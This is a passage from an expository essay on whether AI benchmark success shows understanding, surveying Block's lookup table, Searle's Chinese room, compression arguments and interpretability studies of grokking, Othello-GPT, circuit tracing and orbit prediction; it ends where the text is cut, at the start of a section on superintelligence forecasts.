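GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 will not persuade critics who hold that no number of right answers can show understanding.

1. A system could give every right answer by retrieval.
2. Such a system would understand nothing.
3. So right answers do not show understanding.

The conclusion depends on what "show" means. A single imaginable exception is enough to support it if "show" means "guarantee", but if it means "give good reason to believe", an exception matters only if it might really occur. A make-up artist could paint a measles rash on a child, but a doctor who sees the rash is still right to suspect measles.

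### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine designed to satisfy both premises. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Block's programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and picks again, continuing this way until the hour is up.

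The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". One objection is that every computer merely displays its programmers' intelligence. Block answered that engineers could give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own. But if the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play on both boards comes entirely from them.

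The second premise is hard to deny for this machine. A cook who forgets how to fix a split sauce may work it out again from what she knows about eggs and heat. If someone erases the machine's entries about split sauces, it can't recover them from its entries about eggs, because nothing connects the entries and the machine has no model of cooking. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disputes his reason. It argues that the machine's use of language already shows this, without any need to examine its inner workings.

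A defender of the reductive account can agree that Block's machine is stupid. Block wrote that its whole point is "to substitute memory for intelligence". It has a vast memory, but it doesn't search by generating candidate answers, and it transfers no skill from one conversation to another. Because it lacks search and skill transfer, it is not a counterexample to the reductive account. It does count against defining intelligence by behaviour alone, as Chalmers did for his forecast.

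### Could anyone build it?

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of different sequences of 1,000 words is

20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1,000 × log 20,000) ≈ 10⁴³⁰¹.

Nearly all of these are gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, or roughly five bits per word. By that estimate, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁵, natural sequences of 1,000 words. Block used a similar figure, 10¹⁵⁰⁰, for an hour's conversation, and acknowledged that it exceeds the number of particles in the universe.

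He thought this didn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. If intelligence simply means the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity must be inconceivable, but he had conceived of one. This is a good answer to the claim that sensible replies guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't help a critic who suspects that an actual machine is a lookup table.

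Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how soon a conversation would expose a lookup table. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, or about 2³⁹⁹. Even with one bit per entry, a table would therefore run out of room once messages reached 399 characters, or about 80 words, which people speak in 24 seconds. Shieber repeated the calculation with 10²⁰⁰ bits, and the conversation still took less than a minute. The 8-billion-parameter language model from the memory calculation has room for 28.8 billion bits, or about 2³⁵. A table of that size would run out of room at messages of seven words.

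A judge can try only a few conversations, so a machine might pass because the judge happened to ask what it had stored. Shieber addressed this by treating the test as random sampling. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well in more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is below e^(−*k*/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that does this well can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, and a table of that many wouldn't fit in the universe either.

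The first premise is therefore false of any machine someone could build, if the questions are open-ended and unpredictable. But it can easily be true when the questions come from a published test with a few thousand of them, which is why it was useful to alter familiar problems.

Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have proved that a machine that passes the Turing test is intelligent. Block had already suggested that a modest table combined with simple tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things during a long test. Joseph Weizenbaum's short 1966 program used such tricks to imitate a psychiatrist, picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Informed critics of language models mostly suspect that the models are closer to this mixture of stored answers and simple tricks than to a pure table, and a calculation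 about storage can't rule that out.

### Searle's room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is more famous than Block's machine and is often taken for the same argument. As *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (2020) recounts, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and English instructions for manipulating them. Questions in Chinese come in through a window. He follows the instructions and hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program, since he could run the same program without understanding Chinese.

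*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the man in the room as using a look-up table, but Searle's instructions can be any program, including one that plans, learns and draws inferences. Block objected to one crude way of producing answers, whereas Searle held that any program only manipulates symbols by their shapes, which is never enough to understand what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument a still broader conclusion, that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

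The room's instructions would have to contain more than answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker could ask the room to add any two numbers. As with multiplication, no table could list every result, so the arithmetic part of the instructions must be a procedure.

The best-known objection to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, so that he would be the entire system and still not understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because it assumes that only what the man says in English counts. He will say in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, but if someone asks him in Chinese, the answer that comes out is yes, with as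 much explanation as the questioner wants.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* objects that the systems reply cannot locate the understanding or provide a way to measure it. A questioner can measure functional understanding by asking the room to explain things and to draw conclusions about unfamiliar situations. The room will succeed, because Searle stipulated that it performs like a native speaker. It may still lack meaning or experience of a kind that makes no difference to its answers.

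Shieber explains this disagreement with two comparisons. Some philosophers think intelligence is like a cold, where a person can have the symptoms without the germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, where it would be silly to say that someone who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour is only faking fluency. "Understanding" has a sense that fits each comparison, and the Chinese room doesn't show which sense to prefer.

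Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that language models have fatally undermined Searle's argument. Better performance alone can't undermine it, because Searle assumed perfect performance from the start. His argument therefore gives forecasters no reason to expect any machine to fail at anything.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied their version of the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it's good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

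The octopus handles small talk well. Even when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can give a passable reply, something like "Great work!" Then a bear attacks her. She has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, typically what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on the words cannot learn that relation. Their octopus learns and generalises, which Block's machine does not. Its replies also eventually reveal that it doesn't understand, unlike those of Searle's room, so the argument makes a testable prediction.

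The octopus argument has been a poor predictor of how language models behave. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and got useless continuations, but any current model will give sensible advice. One explanation is that the octopus lacked information rather than meaning. It had overheard only two people, who had never discussed bears, while a language model trains on the writing of millions of people, including some who have encountered bears.

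One could still argue that the model's advice refers to bears only because readers take it that way, but then the octopus argument, like the Chinese room, gives no reason to expect the model to fail. The objection also applies less and less to actual systems. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and a model that gets a report that its code crashed is learning from more than which words follow which.

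### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network which learns to predict text accurately must be "learning a world model", an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes. His argument depends on a link between prediction and compression. A system that gives the next token a probability of *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10, so better prediction means a shorter code.

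Suppose the training text contains a million sums of two random five-digit numbers. Each answer takes about 17 bits to record, so storing them all takes 17 million bits, while a short program for addition might take 300 bits. A learner with little space does far better to learn addition than to store the answers, and language models have very little space relative to their training text. Sutskever claims that the same pressure applies to everything people write about, so that the most compact way to predict what a frightened person will say next is to have some model of fear.

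This is the strongest reply to the whole argument because, if it is correct, no real system could get so many answers right by retrieval without acquiring a model of the subject. The reply has two weak points.

A rule improves compression only if it saves more bits than it takes to store. If the text contained only ten such sums, storing the answers would take 170 bits, which is less than the 300 for the program. Training doesn't literally minimise this total, but a model's limited capacity has a similar effect. We should therefore expect models to have good rules for common topics and patchy coverage of rare ones.

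The other weak point is that the causes of the data are not always the causes a user cares about. Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes a network for classifying photographs of skin lesions. Researchers reported in 2018 that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in pictures of malignant lesions. The network had learned a real fact about how people photograph lesions rather than about cancer. Text, similarly, is a record of what people say, so a model of it will include a good deal about the world along with popular errors and habits of phrasing. Finding out how much of each a given network contains takes experiments on its internals.

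### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They observe that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and propose judging machines the same way.

Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because few humans reach it.

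Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in a letter to the journal, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They apply Block's point that very different processes can produce similar behaviour to real systems. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they haven't seen before, but nobody credits them with flexible reasoning for this.

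The argument's best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material.

This is a real defect, but confidence is behaviour too, and a test that scored it would have caught the difference. The experiment is therefore evidence against tests that score only the final verdict, but it doesn't show, as they conclude, that behaviour in general is poor evidence. They also argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the standard set by Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. That definition is broad, which supports the complaint about narrow benchmarks, but it scores only results,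 so it can't support the demand to look at the process.

The philosopher Edward Feser makes a more radical objection. Following Thomas Aquinas, he takes intelligence to be the capacity to grasp abstract concepts, combine them into judgments and reason from one judgment to another. If that is what the word means, a definition based on performance leaves out intelligence itself, and a machine that meets the definition only simulates it. Chen and colleagues could answer that we can judge other people's grasp of concepts only by their performance. Feser's standard is coherent, but like Searle's it predicts no particular failure, so it applies to the identity reading of the reductive account and not to the sufficiency reading.

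Mitchell is harder to place on either side. In *Jagged Intelligence* she accepts that these systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains, but she thinks their odd and unpredictable errors show that their world models, if they have any, "are not like ours". Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and complains that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals.

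One of her cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and was usually right. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answers themselves, and Hans failed. He had been watching questioners for small, unconscious movements that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst could distinguish arithmetic from cue-reading without examining the inside of the horse, because the two explanations predicted different results when the questioner didn't know the answer.

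### Old proofs and new ones

One such test for language models compares their performance on problems published before and after their training data ends. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before its 2021 cutoff and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that it had seen the earlier problems. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stronger test, because a model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written.

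The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists hundreds of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős and records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted his post. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers, some of them decades old, in which other people had already solved the problems.

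For a few hours, then, readers mistook retrieval for discovery, until they learned otherwise from the publication record. The retrieval was not necessarily trivial, though. An old paper may settle a problem in passing, in different terms or another language, and someone has to recognise that it does.

In early 2026 Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind systematically sorted the two kinds of success. They ran a system based on Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and had experts check the promising results. Most of the candidate solutions were wrong, and others were correct only for an unintended reading of the question. Of the thirteen that held up, eight were solutions the system had found in the literature and five were proofs it had produced that seemed new. Feng and colleagues also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces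 a proof from its training text without any sign that it is doing so.

Problem 728 is a clearer case of discovery. It asks when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *a*. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, proved that this happens infinitely often with *a* + *b* exceeding *n* by roughly any chosen multiple of the logarithm of *n*. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nat Sothanaphan then translated it into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

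The proof turns the question into one about the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. It uses Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century theorem that a prime *p* divides this number once for each carry when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, there are 252 ways to choose 5 things from 10. In base two, 5 is 101, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof then shows by counting that some values of *m* produce many carries in every relevant base at once.

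Nobody has found this result in earlier work, and the Lean check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely. So this one example is enough to refute the claim that language models can only return answers somebody has already written down.

The proof is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI systems retrieve methods. Sothanaphan notes that the overall strategy resembles earlier work on similar questions by Erdős himself and by Carl Pomerance. In Chollet's terms, the system may have retrieved a known kind of argument and adapted it to a new case, or composed a new argument from known pieces. Mathematicians do both, and a referee would accept the paper either way. A proof also doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it. Because Lean is an almost perfect goal test, even a poorly guided search can succeed if it runs long enough.

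On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set of claims, in 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its claim the month before about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. TNW reported that many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns that the results without them may contain errors. The manuscripts include a result on where there are no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry.

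If a manuscript has a Lean proof, mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statement matches the title and that nobody had proved it before. They have to check the other manuscripts' arguments line by line, and those results remain unconfirmed until they do. If even a small fraction of the 722 results are correct and original, it would be implausible that the model had merely found an unnoticed paper, as GPT-5 did in 2025.

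This evidence would not persuade Searle, who could describe every manuscript as the output of a Chinese room. It is relevant to functional understanding, but the definition requires explanation and correct inference in changed conditions, and a finished proof covers only the conditions it was written for. An examiner testing whether a student understood the proof for Problem 728 would change the problem. She might let *a* + *b* exceed *n* by much more than a multiple of the logarithm, then ask the student to explain, without a proof checker, which step fails first and why.

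## What models contain: general rules or collections of shortcuts

Researchers can study the calculations inside a neural network as well as its answers. This matters because very different procedures can give the same answers for a long time. Suppose one program identifies leap years by looking them up in a list, another checks whether the year is divisible by 4, and a third applies the full rule, in which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. All three agree on every year from 1901 to 2099. In 2100 the divide-by-4 shortcut fails, and so does the list unless someone has extended it. Reading the code would reveal this difference in advance, which no test on the earlier years could do.

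Networks are harder to read, because nobody wrote their millions or billions of parameters. While a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that recovers some fact from the activations. It can show that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers delete or overwrite some activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the information. In circuit tracing, they follow the influence of activations step by step from the input to the answer, usually in a simplified copy of the network.

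### A clock with 113 hours

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks trained on such problems first memorised the training examples and then, much later, abruptly began to solve new ones. The researchers called this grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and it trained on 30% of them. It had memorised these sums after roughly 1,400 passes through the training set, but needed about 14,000 to finish learning a rule that worked on the rest.

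The rule treats numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

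For 8 and 7 these give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, the coordinates of 3 o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*a* + *b* − *c*). The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score almost as much, at 0.87. A second dial running at five times the speed widens the gap. Each hour on it is 150°, so the neighbours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. With 113 hours the neighbours are only about 3° apart, so the extra dials matter more. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a later study of the same problem, reports that such networks use three to eight speeds.

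Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the calculation. They also found that the rule had formed gradually, well before the scores on new sums jumped. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers had been masking the rule, and the scores jumped when training removed those answers. Training also shrank every parameter slightly at each step, which makes thousands of separate answers harder to keep than a single rule.

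Patel raised grokking with Chollet as evidence that networks can move from memorising to generalising. Chollet replied that the network first stores each answer, then keeps simplifying what it has stored until the result works on new cases. He called this "memorization plus regularization", where regularisation is pressure towards simpler solutions. Patel asked whether that was another name for generalisation, and Chollet agreed that it leads to generalisation.

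Patel then asked why the process should stop at one skill. He suggested that because one program serving many skills takes less space than a separate program for each, larger models might learn increasingly general rules until they reach fluid intelligence. Chollet accepted that the need to compress makes language models reuse pieces of old programs in new ones. But he expected their generality to remain limited, because a curve fitted to data generalises only near that data. He thought a system would have to search through discrete programs to generalise further.

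As with school algebra, "memorisation" here can only mean storing a rule, and accepting that means accepting most of Patel's argument. But Chollet's point about range still holds. The network can do every sum on one clock, but it would have to train again for a clock with 114 hours. A child who understands clocks would only need to hear the new number of hours.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a quite different network, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But other training settings can produce different methods for the same sums, so a rule found in one network may not be present in another.

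Inside networks, modular multiplication long looked messier than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the tool researchers used to look. On a seven-number clock, leaving out zero, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 6 is 3³ here and 4 is 3⁴, multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, and the answer is 3. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 24 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3. The network was using a dial too, with the numbers arranged in an unfamiliar order. Apparent disorder inside a network may therefore be real, or it may come from looking for the wrong pattern.

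### A board that nobody described

Othello-GPT was an early attempt to find a world model in a network trained like a language model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Probes could recover the state of each square from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network was relying at least partly on an internal representation of the board.

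The first probes had to be fairly complicated. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a simple weighted sum was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. But other researchers who examined the network in 2024 concluded that it worked out the state of the board with many narrow heuristics rather than one procedure.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested what such networks learn next. The researchers trained networks on Othello moves and then on small sets of new examples in which the answer depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board position should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, but these networks often didn't. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real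 one, so it had kept the information needed to predict the next move but lost some other details of the board.

Despite this limitation, the networks had learned something they could transfer. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% of the time if it had not.

### Tracing a language model

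*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could store a direct link from Dallas to Austin and skip the state. The trace did contain such a link, but it also contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. The step from state to capital therefore works on whatever state it receives, as a general rule would.

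They also traced how the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity for "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which then ended in that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Although the model was trained to predict one token at a time, it was choosing an ending in advance and writing the line to reach it. This looks like a small amount of search, though the trace shows a few candidate endings rather than an extended comparison of plans.

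The evidence from addition was more mixed. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another computed its last digit, 5. An estimate of 92, for example, would leave 95 as the only plausible number ending in 5. The model needs both paths to get the exact sum. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar in other language models in 2024 and called it a bag of heuristics. The distinction between shortcuts and a rule is blurry here, because enough complementary shortcuts can cover every case.

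The Anthropic researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples show that a language model can contain general steps and plans, but not how much of its work relies on them.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler's description of planetary orbits as ellipses predicts where a planet will go. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force, gravity, that also explains tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn the force behind them.

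The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. This is less impressive than it sounds, because planets move so little between observations that predicting no movement would score above 0.998, judging by the errors they report. Still, the transformer's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting no movement.

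The researchers then trained the network further to predict forces. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*², where the *m*s are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance.

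As a check, a simple method that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples. So the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it. But the network may not have contained five laws of its own, because the procedure will also fit a formula to plain error. The experiment does show that the network made excellent predictions without learning a notion of force that it could reuse.

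Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a smaller version of the problem. Each received a planet's path with ten force values filled in, but no hint that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although all three models can state Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are from 2025, but their failure resembles that of Gick and Holyoak's subjects, who had read the general's story but didn't use it to solve the tumour problem.

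Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure to the way its data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. This encoding did not show that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and the network never fully learned how the bins were ordered. Since the force depends on distance, a network with a distorted representation of space could hardly find the law.

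Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the network more robust, and varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the force came out at about 0.999. Two positions leave a network little choice, because over a short time step

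next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

and the acceleration comes from the force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and extend it, which also predicts better when the data are noisy.

This reply does more to explain the failure than to remove it. Liu and colleagues used a sun that always pulled with the same strength, whereas Vafa and colleagues used suns of different masses, and two positions alone can't reveal an unknown mass. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for, which would be no help with an undiscovered law. But their result is evidence against the idea that networks can learn only a patchwork. Their networks found a compact description in both cases, and training favoured whichever one made prediction easiest. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a model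 will find the deeper description if nothing in its training rewards it.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same is true of language models. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which good questions can detect. If models misunderstand them in other ways, they can pass the same exams without understanding the concepts. The title compares this to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

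"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 55%, but that is double the actual error rate of about 27%, because the paper scales the errors on this task so that random guessing counts as 100% failure. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

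One objection is that a correct definition proves little in people either, since teachers often meet students who can recite one but not apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter exam that also required several correct classifications, and found only a modest improvement in how well the models did on further questions. Another objection is that the tasks may be hard for people too. The researchers answered with examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, but giving people the same test would have been stronger evidence. Some of the tasks also depend on rhymes, which a model that reads tokens instead of sounds may get wrong for reasons unrelated to the concept.

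The researchers also checked whether models contradict themselves, by asking each one to produce an example and later to judge it. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models scored much better, at 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o3-mini, which suggests that self-contradiction is not inherent in language models. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 misused concepts about as often as the other models, and o3-mini did badly on a separate test in which models graded their own answers to related questions. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it catches a gap that an exam made only of definitions would miss.

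### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) discusses a possible problem that might not show up in any of a model's answers. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time, with no fixed goal. The researchers gave the other network the same architecture and trained it in the usual way to copy the finished skull. The two networks produce practically identical pictures through different calculations. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and later steps build on it, while the copy has no symmetry until the last layer. Changing one connection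 in the bred network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the copy it smears the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because the network computes one idea several times in separate places, and entangled, because unrelated ideas interfere with each other. They compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it would make them perform poorly at the edge of human knowledge, where training examples are scarce. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the danger in causal terms, as the possibility that two networks match on everything anyone has observed but diverge once someone intervenes.

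The copy might look disorderly only because of how researchers viewed it. Multiplication on a clock had looked disorderly too, until researchers found the right way to view it. Kumar and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they re-plotted the activations along different axes and also changed many connections at once in random directions. The bred network's skull still varied sensibly and the copy's still fell apart, so the difference between the two networks is probably real.

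The inference from the skull to language models is much weaker. Visitors to Picbreeder kept pictures whose offspring were interesting, which favours networks that still produce coherent pictures after small changes. The copy had to match only one picture, and nothing rewarded it for reusing half a face. A language model has far too little capacity to store all its training text, so duplicated machinery takes up space it could use for something else. Kumar and colleagues' example from a language model is also old. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three trials. In a newer model, Anthropic's tracing found a component that was reused across different tasks. It helps to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, and it was also active when the model worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

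Kumar and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that larger models may hide the fracture without fixing it, since the skull example shows that a network can produce perfect output while being disorganized inside. That is true, but it means that more good answers can't count against their hypothesis. It has to be tested by seeing what models do when they learn something new, or by inspecting large models, as Anthropic did.

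### What would count as understanding

Some cognitive scientists would not accept any of this as understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul that models have only "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that help them predict, without the grounded concepts that people have. If grounding means contact with the world through a body or the senses, no pattern of activations could provide it. Others in the same debate deny that models have even instrumental knowledge.

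Functional understanding is easier to look for. Researchers would need to find one internal model of a subject that the system uses across many different tasks, alter it, and see all the answers that depend on it change correctly, including answers to questions unlike those in training. Recovering the right facts with a probe is only a first step. The language model in the Texas-for-California swap passed a very small version of this test, and Vafa and colleagues' network failed a larger one, the force problem. Nobody has yet shown anything comparable in a large language model for a whole subject, such as mechanics.

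Models can also be wrong about how they reach their answers. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, but the trace showed no such step. People often misreport how they do mental arithmetic too, so this doesn't disqualify the model, but its explanation was evidence of what it had read about addition rather than of how it adds.

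If researchers did find such an internal model, a defender of the reductive account could fairly say that search produced it and that the network stores it and transfers it to new tasks. A critic who identifies intelligence with understanding could also claim it as support, because the system would be succeeding by having a model of the subject. They would still disagree about which description matters, even though they agreed about how the machine works.

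Finding only shortcuts in models would also be consistent with the reductive account, since Branwen expects a mind to consist of a great many special cases. But it would weaken the sufficiency reading, because shortcuts tend to fail on the unfamiliar problems that a superintelligence would have to solve.

Neither discovery would settle the question for Chollet, who cares how a learner acquired its rule. The network with the 113-hour clock learned an elegant rule, but only after going through 3,831 sums about 14,000 times. That is more than 50 million examples for a skill that a child learns in an afternoon.

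## How memory, search and transfer are turned into forecasts of superintelligence

A forecaster can put up with a slow learner if it runs on a fast enough computer. The clock network went through more than 50 million examples, but a modern graphics chip can process that many small sums in minutes. Forecasts of superintelligence therefore tend to start from how much computation machines will have, and most of them share an argument with four steps:

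1. AI systems get better at remembering, searching and transferring skills as developers give them more computation and data.
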